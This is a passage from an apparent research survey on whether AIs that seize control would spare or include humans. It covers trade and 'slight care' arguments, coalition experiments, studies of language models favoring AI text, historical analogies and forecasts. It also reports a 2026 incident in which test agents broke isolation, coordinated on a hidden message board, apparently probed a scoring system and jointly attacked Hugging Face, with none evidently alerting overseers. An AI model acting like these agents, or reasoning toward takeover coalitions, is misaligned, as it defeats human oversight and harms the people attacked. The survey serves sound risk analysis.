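A related idea is that people who had kept control of their world could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have taken over, and reward the ones that treat their simulated humans well. An AI that really had taken over couldn't rule out being in one of these simulations, so it might spare people just in case. Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) defends using such arguments and traces them to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson.

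All of this requires the AI to reject the causal view of decisions, because on that view nothing it does on Earth can produce paperclips in a place it can't affect. It would also have to consider the trade before it killed everyone. Greenblatt thinks it plausibly would, unless killing people was part of the takeover.

The benefactors might also have better uses for their resources. Soares asks why they would spend them on humans rather than on giant gold obelisks, or anything else they liked. If civilizations nearly always lose control of their AIs, the few that keep control may not have enough resources to rescue all the others.

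Even a generous buyer might not want people to go on living as they do now. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* compares this to a problem with Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is a good bet. That argument is much weaker if there are many possible gods with different demands. Similarly, some buyers might want living people and others an untouched copy in storage. Storage would appeal to an AI that didn't yet know who the buyers were, because it could rebuild people later for anyone who wanted them. Greenblatt answers that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that people consider about as bad as death.

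Greenblatt gives outside payment somewhat more weight than an AI's own concern. He acknowledges that the two are linked, because if kindness toward weaker beings is rare, both AIs and potential buyers are less likely to have it. They therefore shouldn't count as independent chances of survival. Outside payment also seems more speculative, since nobody has observed any of the buyers.

### Peaches and apples

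An AI might slightly prefer a world with people in it and still give them nothing, because it always had a better use for the resources. A reader of Greenblatt's post gives the example of a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents. The shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the grocery budget on apples. Even if saving the Earth took only one galaxy out of a billion, that galaxy would still have about a hundred billion stars, and owning the others wouldn't make it any less useful to the AI.

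Another reader's invented numbers can be used to show how large this problem could be. Suppose an AI loses 1 point for every person it kills and gains 1,000 points for every star it uses. It would give up at most 8 million stars to save 8 billion people, and the reader concludes that it would slow its expansion to save them. But if slowing down meant losing a whole galaxy of 100 billion stars, the AI would lose 100 trillion points to save 8 billion, so it would let everyone die. Even if saving people as uploads meant losing only a thousandth as many stars, the AI would lose 100 million, more than twelve times the most it would give up.

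The same comparison produces the high minimum alignments in Mohseni's model. Here a larger universe makes things worse for people. A month's delay loses roughly the same fraction of the reachable galaxies however many there are, so if there were ten times as many, the AI would lose ten times as many by waiting, while people would be worth no more to it than before.

Greenblatt replied that by slight care he means being willing to give up a billionth of one's resources, however much that billionth could achieve. An AI with this attitude would make small sacrifices in the decisions it actually faced, and would keep making them after learning how much it had. He thinks people often act this way. Even fairly utilitarian people, who judge actions by their total consequences, probably wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. He agrees that an AI that cared only about the final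 arrangement of matter would have no reason to favor the people already using some of it.

This answers the objection only for AIs that judge amounts as a share of their wealth. The reader who wrote about peaches agreed that people often think this way, but thought it a bad fit for AIs trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for achieving results. Another commenter argued that a superintelligence that ignored scale in this way would be worse at many other tasks. Greenblatt doesn't think it obvious that very capable minds would value resources so uniformly. It would also help people if AIs valued each additional resource less as they gained more.

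Even an AI that divided its wealth among many causes might not spend any of it on people. Yudkowsky notes that Arnault would run out of money before spending $77 on each of three billion things, and there are many more possible things than that. The AI would need either a particular interest in people or a general principle that covers them. One commenter on Soares's post suggests that an AI trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of weaker beings. Such an AI wouldn't make an effort to create humans, but it would leave existing ones alone.

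### Kept or remade

Soares told Christiano that he considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans". He doubts that this would save us, because the AI might prefer an improved version, just as people who preserve a wilderness might also redesign it so that the animals stop suffering. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* similarly notes that a plush toy can satisfy someone's wish for a pet. An AI that learned to seek praise during training might be satisfied by crude simulated humans who praised its work all day.

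Christiano thinks this misdescribes what kindness usually involves. Someone who tries to help others and finds that they hate the plan will normally try something else. An AI with such concern wouldn't need a complete theory of human values to notice that people don't want to die.

Soares replied that doing what people ask can also ruin them. An AI might grant wishes that only very careful people could survive, or lead people to a result they would have rejected at the start, through a series of changes that they accepted one at a time. But by the end of the exchange, Christiano had moved Soares somewhat toward thinking that a misaligned AI would keep existing people alive and warp them in some direction it preferred.

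Christiano seems right about an AI that cares what people want, but Soares's worry applies to one that cares what people are like. Training could plausibly produce either. Whether remade people count as having survived depends partly on how survival is defined. Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI turns them into very different people without their informed consent, for example by rewiring their brains to approve of it. His estimate of about a 25% chance of human extinction after a takeover already includes such outcomes.

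### One caring member of a coalition

Sparing people would take only a small share of the AIs' combined resources, but it could put a single AI far behind in a race. Christiano thinks conflict among AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Growing a few days faster hardly changes how much all the AIs will eventually have, but it might let one of them take a much larger share from the others. An AI that stopped to build shelters for humans could lose to a rival that kept growing.

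A coalition whose members can make binding deals avoids this problem, so one member that cares about people might be enough. Suppose twenty AIs hold equal shares and a pause would reduce each share by a billionth. If only one AI cared about people, it could make up the other nineteen's losses by giving them 19 billionths of its own share. Without a binding deal, it would have to rely on all the others to pause voluntarily. Trust among AIs, which can help them push people out of power, could therefore also help people survive afterwards.

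Slight care offers much less protection during the takeover itself. If killing most people would raise an AI's chance of success from 98% to 99%, sparing them would mean giving up an expected 1% of everything it hoped to gain, which is ten million times as much as a billionth. Weaker AIs are more likely to face this choice because human resistance would be a greater threat to them. Greenblatt also expects that the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that at least one would benefit from mass deaths, for example from a pandemic.

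He gives two other ways slight care could fail. An impatient AI might be unwilling to accept a month's delay, although such an AI would also have less reason to take over and more reason to accept a deal. Or an AI might never get around to saving people. Human organizations rarely do a good job on tiny priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to their main work, but an AI already reorganizing the whole planet might find it easier.

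### What people would get

Slight concern for humans could be enough for them to survive, but perhaps not for much more. People might spend the rest of their lives in shelters on a ruined planet, or they might get their own star and be far richer than before AI, since this would take so little more of the AI's resources. Which of these happens depends on what the AI cares about. In the example with points, the AI gains only 10 points from what people would do with a star, so it would keep every star even if it had decided to spare everyone.

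Humans would find it much harder to get a say in how the AIs used the rest of the universe, because that could use up far more than a billionth of the AIs' resources. Greenblatt expects people to lose power after a takeover even if they all survive. AIs that cared slightly about humans might let them govern the Earth or a star of their own. But the AIs would still have a reason to stop people from building another superintelligence, so people could run their own affairs only as long as they couldn't threaten the AIs.

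## Experiments and incidents with people and AI agents

All the experimental evidence on how AIs would choose their allies is indirect. Some of it comes from games in which three people of unequal strength choose allies. The rest comes from experiments with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and from a break-in that hundreds of AI agents carried out together in July 2026.

### The weakest of three players

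*An Experimental Study of Coalitions in the Triad* (Vinacke and Arkoff, 1957) tested Caplow's predictions with a board game in which three players raced tokens. The experimenter rolled a die, and each player moved the number rolled multiplied by their strength, so the strongest player won if everyone played alone. Two players could ally by combining their strengths and the spaces they had covered, and they bargained over how to share the prize.

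Shelly's 1968 thesis, *A Test of a Stochastic Model of Coalition Formation Under Two Conditions*, reprints counts from 90 games among three players with strengths of 4, 3 and 2. The two weaker players allied in 59 games, the strongest and weakest in 20, and the strongest and middle in 9. Nobody allied in the other 2 games. The weakest player was therefore in 79 of the 88 alliances, and the strongest was in 29.

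A single weak player facing two equally strong ones also did well, getting into an alliance in 64 of 90 games. The two strong players allied without it in 15.

Weak players did much worse when one player was stronger than the other two combined. In one such set of 90 games, no alliance formed in 60, so the strongest player won alone. In 22 others, the strongest player took a partner they didn't need. Shelly suggests that the players, who went through six different patterns of strength, had learned to value alliances for their own sake. A dominant AI might not value alliances in this way.

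Two other psychologists, Harold Kelley and A. J. Arrowood, argued in 1960 that players in this game saw differences in power that didn't exist. With strengths of 4, 3 and 2, any two players can beat the third, so each has a third of the power by Shapley and Shubik's index. If every pair were equally likely, the weakest player would be in two thirds of the alliances instead of nine tenths.

This seems a little unfair to the players, because the strongest won if nobody allied, which gave the other two a reason to ally. Jerome Chertkoff's 1966 experiment removed that advantage by modeling the game on a political convention, where nobody could win without an alliance. The weakest player was still in 23 of 24 alliances.

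In another experiment, Vinacke and three colleagues explained to some players how power was really distributed. This didn't make the three possible alliances equally common overall, although they were closer to equal among players who understood the explanation best. Very capable AIs would presumably understand it too, so people shouldn't count on AIs overrating weak partners.

Weak players might also be popular because they settle for less, as Gamson's theory predicts. *Uelative Conflict* (Cole, 1970), a thesis on three-person duels, tested this by fixing in advance how allies would divide the prize. The table compares its results with those of the two earlier experiments, in which players bargained over the division. In every experiment, any two players could beat the third.

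| Experiment | Strongest and middle | Strongest and weakest | Middle and weakest | Alliances with the weakest player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinacke and Arkoff | 9 | 20 | 59 | 90% |
| Chertkoff | 1 | 9 | 14 | 96% |
| Cole, division in proportion to strength | 3 | 3 | 107 | 97% |
| Cole, equal division | 42 | 28 | 75 | 71% |

When allies had to divide the prize equally, the weakest player lost most of its advantage. Shelly had found no reliable difference between the two ways of dividing it, but he tested only 40 groups. If Cole is right, accepting a small share would make people most attractive to AIs as partners.

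### Allies who can turn on each other

In the games in the table, nobody could betray a partner and take the whole prize. Cole also compared duels in which allies had to keep the peace until the end with duels in which they could attack each other once they had eliminated the third player. With strengths of 9, 6 and 3, players formed 59 alliances when allies had to keep the peace and 7 when they could attack each other. With strengths of 8, 6 and 4, the numbers were 58 and 17.

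The players also wanted different partners in the two versions. They tended to choose the opponent who would be most dangerous as an enemy when allies had to keep the peace, and the one who could do them the least damage later when betrayal was possible. This pattern was clear for two of the three sets of strengths that Cole compared, but not for the set 8, 6 and 4.

When one player was stronger than the other two combined and betrayal was possible, the weaker players preferred to ally with each other. Cole thinks they expected the strongest to eliminate its ally once the third player was gone. The same fear prevents many alliances in Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model. A weak player was a safe ally but had good reason to refuse a stronger one. An AI might likewise prefer people to a rival AI as allies because people couldn't betray it, and people might refuse because it could betray them.

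A common rival can make groups more inclusive. In *Intra-Group Power Relations, Strategy, and Decisions in Inter-Triad Competition*, Vinacke (1963) had groups of three compete against each other for money. Members had unequal numbers of votes, which they used to choose their group's entry in each contest and to divide half of any prize. Most of the 40 groups agreed unanimously in more than half of their games, usually without regard to who had the most votes. In the original board game, where players competed only within their own group, only 2 of 30 male groups had formed an alliance of all three. An AI coalition might likewise keep people as members, but only while it had a dangerous rival.

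Vinacke also noticed in his earlier experiments that men tended to bargain ruthlessly while women tried to be fair to everyone. He attributed this to attitudes that vary with upbringing and age as well as sex. The same distribution of strength could therefore produce different coalitions depending on what the players cared about. This is a reason not to predict AI coalitions from power alone.

### Players with an AI label

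People's attitudes to AI also affect how they bargain. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people played a similar game online. Three players had two minutes to divide 12 points, and any two could settle the division by agreeing on it for ten seconds. Each point was worth about 25 pence at the start and nothing at the end, so everyone had a reason to settle quickly.

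The screen labeled each opponent as human or AI, but all the players were human, and none of them knew which label the others saw. Groups kept the same members and labels for ten rounds. This design isolates the effect of the label, because players with an AI label had the same abilities and power as everyone else.

In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned an average of £0.725 per round, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by players labelled as human. They joined the final agreement in 83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2% for players labelled as human. When they did join, they earned an average of £0.873, compared with £0.996. Godazgar and colleagues attribute 71% of the gap to these worse terms and 29% to exclusion from agreements. This breakdown is descriptive, because whether a player joined an agreement was itself a result of the bargaining.

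Players labeled as AI got worse terms from the opening offers onward. When players labeled as human faced one opponent with each label, they first offered 3.3 points to the human and 2.4 to the supposed AI. Players who didn't know that they themselves were labeled as AI made almost the same distinction, offering 3.2 and 2.6.

Across all the groups, about 58% of agreements included all three players, although any two could have kept everything. That is more often than Riker's size principle would suggest. Even in these three-player agreements, players with an AI label in mixed groups earned about £0.12 less per round. Counting only how often they were included in agreements would have missed most of their disadvantage.

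The gap was nearly twice as large when two of the three players were labeled human (£0.223) as when two were labeled AI (£0.117). It was about the same whether the instructions described the AI as acting for a person (£0.148) or for itself (£0.160), although the experiment couldn't rule out a modest difference. People who let an AI bargain for them might therefore get worse terms from other people.

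The gap didn't clearly shrink over the ten rounds either, though other experiments suggest it can. Jiang and colleagues (2025) report that people learned to prefer trustworthy AI partners to human ones. Wang and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents that acted fairly overcame people's reluctance to cooperate, but selfish or altruistic agents did not. People may therefore be reacting partly to how they expect an AI to behave.

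Because no AI took part, Godazgar and colleagues' experiment is evidence about how people treat supposed AIs, not how AIs would treat people. It bears most directly on whether people would offer AIs enough to win them as allies. The stingy first offers give some support to Finnveden's doubt that they would. But all the players came from the United States, and each could win at most about £3. People might be more generous if an AI could help them prevent a takeover.

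### Whether language models favor AI writing

*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models favor text written by language models over text written by people. Models were asked to recommend one of two products, research papers or films. Both options were the same item, but a person had written one description and a language model the other. The experiment covered 109 products, 100 papers and 250 films. The five models tested included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old.

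The models chose the AI-written descriptions more often than people did. When GPT-4 had written the AI version, the results were:

| Item | Models that chose GPT-4's version | People who chose GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

The differences were smaller for papers and films than for products. Models chose the film summaries written by GPT-3.5 56% of the time, and people chose them 57% of the time.

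The comparison with people is important because the AI descriptions might have been better, but it rests on only 13 research assistants, about six for each type of item. The models also tended to choose by position, and one picked whichever product came first 73% of the time. Laurito and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, which keeps this tendency from favoring the human or the AI descriptions but pushes the results toward 50%, so the models' real preference could be stronger than the results suggest.

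Yu points out in a published letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* (2025), that the models weren't told who had written each text, and argues that they may not have been responding to AI authorship as such. If they simply favor a certain style, a person could benefit equally by having a model write the advertisement. Laurito and colleagues recognize this possibility and worry that people might have to pay for AI writing to avoid discrimination. They also consider a more speculative future in which AI agents do business directly with each other and gradually push people to the margins of the economy. That would resemble the model by Cai and colleagues in which AIs buy only from each other, but it would result from the AIs' preferences rather than from better products.

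If the models were favoring their own kind, we might expect each to choose its own writing most often. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) tested this by reanalyzing nearly 22,000 of the choices. All five models had both written and judged descriptions, so the study could compare how often each model chose its own writing with how often the others chose it. The analysis adjusted for differences in how attractive each model's descriptions were and how strongly each model preferred AI writing in general.

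Models chose their own product descriptions over human ones 78.8% of the time, and chose other models' over human ones 77.5% of the time. Across all three types of item, a model's own writing had an advantage of 1.9 percentage points over other models' writing (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6). Żatuchin calculates that the experiment had a 97% chance of detecting an advantage of 5 points, so it is good evidence against a large effect but not against a very small one. By comparison, the models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 41 to 59 percentage points more often than people did.

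A 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues seems to contradict this. Models answered questions using two passages, one of them written by a model, and they favored their own passages, by about 15 points according to Żatuchin. But a passage that a model writes to answer a question repeats the answer the model would already give, so the models may have favored the content rather than the source. Models from the same family also favored each other's passages, although the experiment included only two families.

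Other evidence also suggests that style explains much of this behavior. In his review of earlier work, Żatuchin cites an experiment in which rewriting two answers in the same style reduced models' preference for their own by a third to a half. He also cites two teams that tested ten models and found that the models couldn't consistently recognize their own writing. This suggests that current models couldn't rely on writing alone to find copies of themselves to cooperate with, though they could try other methods.

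A preference shared by models from different companies could matter more to people than each model's loyalty to its own model, because it could disadvantage people almost everywhere. But a model that recommends a coffee maker because of its description neither gains nor gives up anything by doing so. Choosing an ally requires judging what each candidate can offer and whether it will keep its word. These experiments tested neither judgment, so they should have little effect on an estimate of whether AIs would ally against people.

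### The attack on Hugging Face

A real incident gives more direct evidence of AI agents cooperating. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been in contact, although OpenAI's setup was supposed to isolate them from each other. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of the 1,200 joined the attack.

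METR's investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring system worked, not to steal the answers. The agents were all working on the same kind of test, so information that helped one could help many. That could explain their behavior without supposing that they disliked people or wanted power.

The incident supports Finnveden's expectation that AIs would find a way to communicate with each other. It also shows that agents with similar interests and a shared message board can cooperate on a large scale without merging or proving to each other that they are trustworthy.

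The incident is less encouraging for anyone relying on an AI agent to inform on the others. The attack ended on July 13, but OpenAI found only on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. If any agent tried to warn people, the warning doesn't seem to have reached the right ones in time. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of raising the alarm, the chance that none would do so was less than one in 100,000. So if none did, that would suggest that the agents were extremely unlikely to inform, or that their choices weren't independent. But they didn't all behave alike, since hundreds stayed out of the attack. The incident also didn't test Redwood Research's proposal, which depends on giving AIs a reason to come forward.

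The agents may not have regarded each other's tasks as their own. In the essay *Help peer*, the blogger Goedecke quotes an agent's private reasoning about a request for help. The incident appears to be the same one, although he dates it to May. The agent wrote, "Help peer, but our task doesn't benefit", then reasoned that the group might find a method that everyone could use. Goedecke takes this as a sign that current models cooperate when it serves their own task, rather than because they see other copies as part of themselves.

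One line of reasoning from one agent doesn't show how the other 1,200 or so were thinking. But if Goedecke is right, the agents' cooperation was conditional even though they all came from a single company and helping another agent took little away from their own work. Misaligned AIs from rival companies could have conflicting goals, and they would have to agree on who got what after a takeover. The agents on the message board never had to divide anything of lasting value, so the incident doesn't show whether AIs like these would keep such an agreement.

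Goedecke doubts that AI developers are heading toward systems whose copies all share one identity. He says companies mostly train agents to do well individually, and when agents work together, one usually gives orders to the rest. He expects powerful AIs to have separate interests and to fall into the same prisoner's dilemmas as people. If so, distrust among AIs might still give humans some of the protection it gives them in coalition models, provided humans still had enough power to matter.

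According to Goedecke, the agents came to suspect an impostor among them, because anyone could post on the board. People might be able to use such suspicion to disrupt a conspiracy, for example by posting false messages. But about 700 agents still attacked together despite it, and more capable AIs would have a strong incentive to find a way to verify each other's identities.

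## Historical and biological comparisons

European empires, unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, had something of lasting value to divide, and some writers who expect AI systems to exclude people treat the empires as a warning. *A Common-Sense Case* uses its example of a tribe caught between two colonial powers to show how parties that frequently negotiate can settle at the expense of one that doesn't. A commenter elsewhere points out that European states fought each other constantly, yet divided much of Africa, Asia and South America among themselves more or less peacefully. The commenter imagines a Native American prophet who would have been disastrously wrong to share Robin Hanson's hope and expect to benefit from whatever laws kept the peace among Europeans.

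The same commenter sees a longer trend in which the side that coordinated better won, even though its members never made peace among themselves. Hunter-gatherers could band together against a tiger, and farming societies could send professional soldiers after hunter-gatherers who had raided a village.

### The peace of 1763

The colonial comparison is easiest to test on a particular treaty. Many native nations in North America fought alongside France against Britain in the Seven Years' War. The French governor surrendered Canada at Montreal on 8 September 1760, on terms reprinted in the Canadian Studies Centre Ruhr's *Die Artikel der Kapitulationsurkunden von 1759 und 1760*. In Article 40, he asked that France's Indian allies keep the lands they lived on, not be punished for having fought, and keep their religion and missionaries. The British general agreed, except that the French bishop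 could not send new missionaries. The document names only the two commanders as parties.

The Treaty of Paris, signed in February 1763, then gave Britain France's territory east of the Mississippi. It did not mention the native peoples who lived there, as the historian Colin Calloway notes in *The Scratch of a Pen*. They complained that a foreign king had no right to transfer land they had never given up.

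So far this fits the warning, but the treaty didn't settle what Britain could actually do with the land. British officials believed they could now dictate to the Indians, and a confederation of native nations went to war that spring. About 3,500 warriors faced about 3,000 British soldiers and killed some 450 of them, along with about as many civilians. In October, George III forbade colonists to settle west of the Appalachian Mountains. According to Macmillan's history textbook *The American Promise*, the aim was to minimize violence. The king's proclamation "reserved" the land for hunting but avoided calling it Indian property. The next summer, at Fort Niagara, British negotiators made a treaty with many of the nations.

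The native nations had no say in Paris, but they had enough leverage to win back some of the rights the treaty had ignored. They lost this gain in 1783, when Britain ceded the same land to the new United States, again without mentioning the people who lived on it. Little Turkey, a Cherokee chief, said that "the peacemakers and our Enemies have talked away our lands at a Rum Drinking".

Another outcome was possible that year, because France's foreign minister wanted to stop the United States at the Appalachians and reserve the land beyond them as Indian country. The British minister preferred to let Americans settle there because he expected them to trade with Britain. The native nations' prospects therefore depended on which outside power got its way. The American negotiators signed the preliminary peace without telling France, their ally, so even a strong ally could be left out of the deal.

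A treaty promise didn't necessarily help either. The Treaty of Ghent, which Britain and the United States signed in December 1814 to end the War of 1812, contained an article restoring the possessions and rights that native nations had held in 1811. According to the US National Park Service, the American government largely ignored the article and Britain showed little interest in enforcing it. The article wasn't a credible commitment, because Britain was the only power that could have punished a violation and had little reason to do so.

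One of France's allies did better by negotiating for itself. Three days before the surrender at Montreal, the chief of the Huron-Wendat of Lorette, who had retreated with the French army, approached a British general. According to the Canadian Encyclopedia's *Murray Treaty of Longueuil (1760)*, his people came under British protection, received safe passage home and got the same terms as Canadian militiamen, with no punishment for having fought. The French army was still in the field, so each ally that left it was probably worth something to Britain. Redwood Research's proposal to make deals with early AIs relies on similar timing, though in that case the AI is the weaker party.

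The record only modestly supports the argument about frequent negotiation. France and Britain had spent years at war and didn't need a habit of bargaining with each other to ignore the Indians. France could no longer protect its allies, and Britain thought it no longer had to please them. The settlement between the two powers was also fragile. French agents were surveying the English coast for a new invasion almost as soon as the treaty was signed, and France later helped the American colonies break away.

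The British writer William Burke warned against taking Canada from France because he thought fear of a French neighbor kept the colonies loyal to Britain. In coalition theory, too, removing one rival can change which of the remaining players need each other.

### Tlaxcala

The best-known case on the other side is Tlaxcala, an independent state in central Mexico that had long been at war with the Aztec Empire. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with 450 soldiers, 100 sailors and 16 horses, according to Indigenous Mexico's *Indigenous Tlaxcala*. That force was too small to conquer an empire. Tlaxcala gave him supplies and fighters. After the Aztecs drove him out of their capital, what remained of his army retreated to Tlaxcala in the summer of 1520. He couldn't be sure of his welcome, because some Tlaxcalan leaders opposed the alliance. The Spaniards and their allies took the Aztec capital in August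 1521.

According to Mexico News Daily, the agreement let Tlaxcala keep a separate identity and gave it privileges that other native peoples lacked, in return for loyalty to the Spanish king and conversion to Catholicism. The exact promises are uncertain. In 1562, Tlaxcala's council claimed that Cortés had promised several towns and freedom from all tribute. But the council was then disputing the city's tribute payments, so it had a motive to overstate the promise.

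Tlaxcala received much of what it had hoped for. In 1535, the king gave it the title of city. The Spaniards didn't build their own city on top of it, as they usually did, or divide its people's labor and tribute among individual colonists. The Newberry Library's *The Persistence of Nahua Culture* lists royal grants of privileges to the Tlaxcalans in documents dated from 1732 to 1808, the last of them 287 years after the conquest.

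However, the terms did not enforce themselves, and Tlaxcala had to keep reminding the stronger Spanish of their debt for centuries. Mexico News Daily's *Tlaxcala’s role in the Conquest led to ongoing cultural repercussions* describes Spaniards breaking promises and Tlaxcalans appealing to the Crown to get their rights recognized. Around 1552, the city government commissioned a huge painting of the conquest, the Lienzo de Tlaxcala, which *Tlaxcala Under Spanish Rule* treats as part of a campaign to influence the king.

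By the grades of inclusion used here, Tlaxcala survived as a community and kept some say over its own affairs, but had no say over the empire it had helped to build. It is harder to judge whether its people were at least as well off as before. They were free of their old enemy, but they had to accept a foreign king and a new religion, and European diseases killed many of them.

Spain also still needed Tlaxcala for some time. Tlaxcalans helped conquer Guatemala, and in 1591 they founded a settlement beside Saltillo, in the north. Spain's need for them could explain why their privileges lasted through the 16th century, but it explains less well why they lasted into the 18th. By then, the written grants and the habit of appealing to the king may have mattered more. This gives some support to Hanson's idea that a strong party can keep respecting a weak one's rights to protect its own legal order.

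But Tlaxcala could appeal to a king who was stronger than the colonists and had reasons to reward loyalty. If a coalition of AIs controlled everything, people would have no stronger power to appeal to.

### Mitochondria and horses

In biology, the gap between partners can be much wider. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its usable energy, descend from bacteria that once lived on their own, and they have persisted inside much larger hosts. Mohseni argues that this isn't encouraging for a weak partner, because the host still needs what its mitochondria do, and most of their genes have moved into the host's nucleus, which gives the host control over them.

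The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion after acquiring a biochemical pathway that made the mitochondrion dispensable. In Mohseni's model, the organism's independence from its mitochondrion had reached 1. The case fits his argument well but is unusual, because animals, plants and fungi have generally kept their mitochondria. Dependence can last a very long time when nothing better replaces the weaker partner. An AI that can design its own replacements for human work wouldn't have to wait for evolution to supply them.

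Most of the horse and mule population in the United States also disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles could do the animals' work. This seems closer to the case of humans and AI, because the stronger side, humans, invented the replacement deliberately and within a few generations. Humans controlled the horses' breeding, so they could reduce the population by raising fewer of them, without waging war on them.

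Horses survived as a species partly because some people liked them, which is the kind of slight care Christiano hopes for. That care sustained far fewer horses than the old economy had. An estimate that counts any surviving remnant as inclusion would treat this case as a success, but one based on how many individuals keep their place would not.

People today have advantages that horses lacked when tractors replaced them. They own land, make contracts and have a chance to stop the development of advanced AI, although property and contracts protect them only while someone enforces the law.

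### The case for peaceful outcomes

Brennan-Marquez draws the opposite lesson from nature in an essay surveying relations between species and between human groups. He argues that powerful agents with conflicting aims overwhelmingly settle into mutual benefit, avoidance or indifference.

His example of mutual benefit between potential enemies is the gelada, a monkey that lets Ethiopian wolves roam among its young. The leading explanation is that the wolves keep other predators away, while the monkeys help the wolves find rodents, which are easier prey. Partners can also be very unequal. People could wipe out bees, for example, but have good reason to protect them because they pollinate plants.

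Avoidance is common when fighting would take more effort than it is worth. Swimmers move away from jellyfish instead of trying to exterminate them. Companies and criminal gangs often look for new markets rather than destroy a rival, because a desperate rival retaliates and each further step toward destroying it takes more resources. Indifference is the most common pattern, since people ignore most species, including nearly all plankton.

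Brennan-Marquez expects the same patterns with AI, even if it is far more capable than people. Greater ability makes it easier to eliminate a weaker party, but also easier to avoid it or work with it. People who invented a weapon that could kill whole schools of jellyfish might use it only on the few that got in a diver's way. He also thinks that people and ants fail to trade mainly because they can't communicate, a barrier that wouldn't exist between people and AI. An AI that wanted rare orchids, for example, might search for them itself and hire people to collect them. He concludes that even a misaligned AI would be quite unlikely to destroy or subjugate humanity.

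His point about communication is good, because communication removes one reason the strong have ignored the weak. The argument about ability is less convincing. A swimmer loses only a few seconds by avoiding a jellyfish, but an AI that avoided people would have to leave them the land and energy they use. In Mohseni's model, a more capable AI gives up more by doing so. Eliminating people and avoiding them also may not become easier at the same rate.

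Brennan-Marquez acknowledges that indifference can be deadly and gives the example of rainforest species that people destroy without meaning to. He thinks people would be safe with an AI whose goal was to master the game of Go, but in great danger from one whose goal was to turn the Earth into a perfect sphere. His survey doesn't indicate which kind of goal an AI would have.

He also counts some outcomes that others would call failures as non-catastrophic. Avoidance includes the relationship between people and mosquitoes, in which enormous numbers of mosquitoes die. Mutual benefit includes domestication, which he suggests has been good for Bengal cats because they no longer have to search for food. Mohseni considers domestication the outcome that people hope to avoid. The two disagree more about whether survival and comfort are enough without a say than about what happens to domesticated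 animals.

### Why the cases give no base rate

A base rate is how often something happens across a class of cases, such as the fraction of weak allies that keep their rights after a victory. It would be a useful starting point for an estimate, but these examples can't supply one because writers chose them to make a point. Suppose history contains 100 alliances between a strong party and a weak one. Anyone looking for a betrayal would find one whether the strong party betrayed its ally in 10 of them or in 90, so a single example barely helps us tell the two possibilities apart.

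Tlaxcala is an especially unrepresentative example. Other peoples who resented Aztec rule also joined the Spaniards, but none became as famous or as well rewarded.

Counting many more cases, as Brennan-Marquez does with species, doesn't solve the problem, because the answer depends on which species we count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people share the planet with a million species, want the habitat of 10,000 of them and wipe out 5,000 of those. They have destroyed 0.5% of all species, but 50% of those whose habitat they wanted. The 50% figure would be more relevant to an AI that wanted the Earth's land and energy, while the 0.5% figure might suit one that wanted very little.

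The same group can also be used as an example of inclusion or exclusion, depending on the year chosen. Britain promised France's native allies their lands in 1760, ignored them in the treaty of February 1763, reserved land for them that October and gave it away in 1783.

Even a complete and fair count of historical cases would need a large adjustment for AI, because the gaps in ability between human groups were small. Native nations could field armies about as large as Britain's in the region, and Tlaxcalans learned to argue their case before a Spanish king. People might be unable to do either against a superintelligence. A wider gap would make people less useful as allies, but it could also make them less dangerous and reduce the share of resources needed to keep them alive.

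The stronger side in these alliances also usually needed something from the weaker side. Cortés needed soldiers and a refuge, and colonial powers generally relied on local labor and knowledge of the land. If the weaker side was usually included, that would therefore be only weak evidence about AIs that could do without people. A low rate of inclusion would be more worrying, since it would mean that the strong often excluded the weak while still having a use for them.

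## The probability estimates that have been published

There is no usable base rate from history, so people who estimate humanity's prospects rely mostly on judgment. Few of them, if any, have estimated the probability that a winning coalition of AIs would include people. Most published numbers are for related questions, such as whether anyone survives, how many people die or whether AIs end up in control. For example, *The Polarity Problem*, by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, gives a 92% chance that a single AI ends up alone.

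### A bet on a balance among AIs

The closest thing to a direct estimate comes from a prediction market, Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*. Traders bet play money on what the reason will be if things go well once AI can match people at most kinds of thinking. They gave 1.5% to the answer that many competing AIs keep each other in check, and that humanity is part of this balance and gets a large share of the universe. They gave 1.3% to the answer that early AIs can't align their own successors and so work honestly with people on the problem.

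Traders assume an okay outcome, and the 1.5% is their estimate of the chance that it came about through a balance among AIs. It isn't the chance that people would do well if AIs formed such a balance. Suppose, for illustration, that an okay outcome has a 30% chance and a balance has a 20% chance. The chance of a balance that works out well for people is then 0.3 × 0.015, or 0.45%, which is about 2% of cases with a balance. If an okay outcome had a 60% chance and a balance only 5%, the same market price would imply that people do well in 18% of cases with a balance.

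The market also sets a high bar for an okay outcome, which must achieve at least 20% of the best possible future's value without people alive today dying or suffering some other awful fate. Humanity could get its own star, live far better than before AI and still fall short of 20%, though one reader thought that even 0.00002% would feel great.

The Manifold market's prices are also unstable. The answer that a misaligned AI's strange goals happen to produce an okay outcome stood at 33% in an earlier snapshot and 1.3% in a later one, and one trader reported pushing it from 1% to 8%. Traders can't collect if everyone dies, which may distort prices further. Yudkowsky, who wrote the list of answers, warned that dividing good outcomes into 15 stories makes them seem more likely than they are.

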